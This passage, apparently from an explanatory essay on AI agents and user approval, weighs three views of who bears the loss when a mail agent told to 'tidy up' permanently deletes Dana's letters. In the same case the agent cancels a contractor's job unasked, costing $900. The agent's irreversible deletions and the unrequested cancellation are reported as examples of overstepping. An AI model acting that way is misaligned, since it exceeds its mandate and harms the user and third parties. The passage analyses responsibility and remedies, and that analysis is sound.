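| An approval must be understood | Authorized no permanent deletion, though she was a little careless not to keep copies | Answers for an agent that deleted mail on a vague request | Answers for treating her click as permission it didn't have |
| A fairly requested approval counts | Would bear much of the loss if a plain warning had appeared | Answers for any risks it hid from the provider | Answers for leaving "permanently" out of the prompt |
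| Approval is the wrong safeguard | Bears little of it, whatever she clicked | Answers for making irreversible deletion part of tidying | Answers for requesting a power the task didn't need |

On all three views, the mail provider bears a large share of the responsibility because it could have prevented the loss most easily. The views would differ if the prompt had included a clear warning and Dana had still clicked "Allow" within two seconds. Defenders of fair requests would then put most of the loss on her. On the demanding view, she still wouldn't have authorized the deletion, but the provider would be less to blame for thinking she had. Critics of approval would say the warning hardly changed the provider's responsibility, since the provider could have used the trash folder.

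The cancelled job is simpler, because "tidy up" didn't cover it on any of these views. The contractor can seek his $900 from Dana, and she can seek it from the two companies. The developer is probably more to blame here than for the letters, since its agent decided to cancel the job without being asked. The provider shares the blame because it let the agent send mail without requiring a draft or a delay.

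Some duties apply before everyone agrees on these shares. The provider can search its backups for the letters and give Dana a record of what the agent deleted and sent. Dana should tell the contractor about the mistake as soon as she learns of it, while he may still be able to return the timber.
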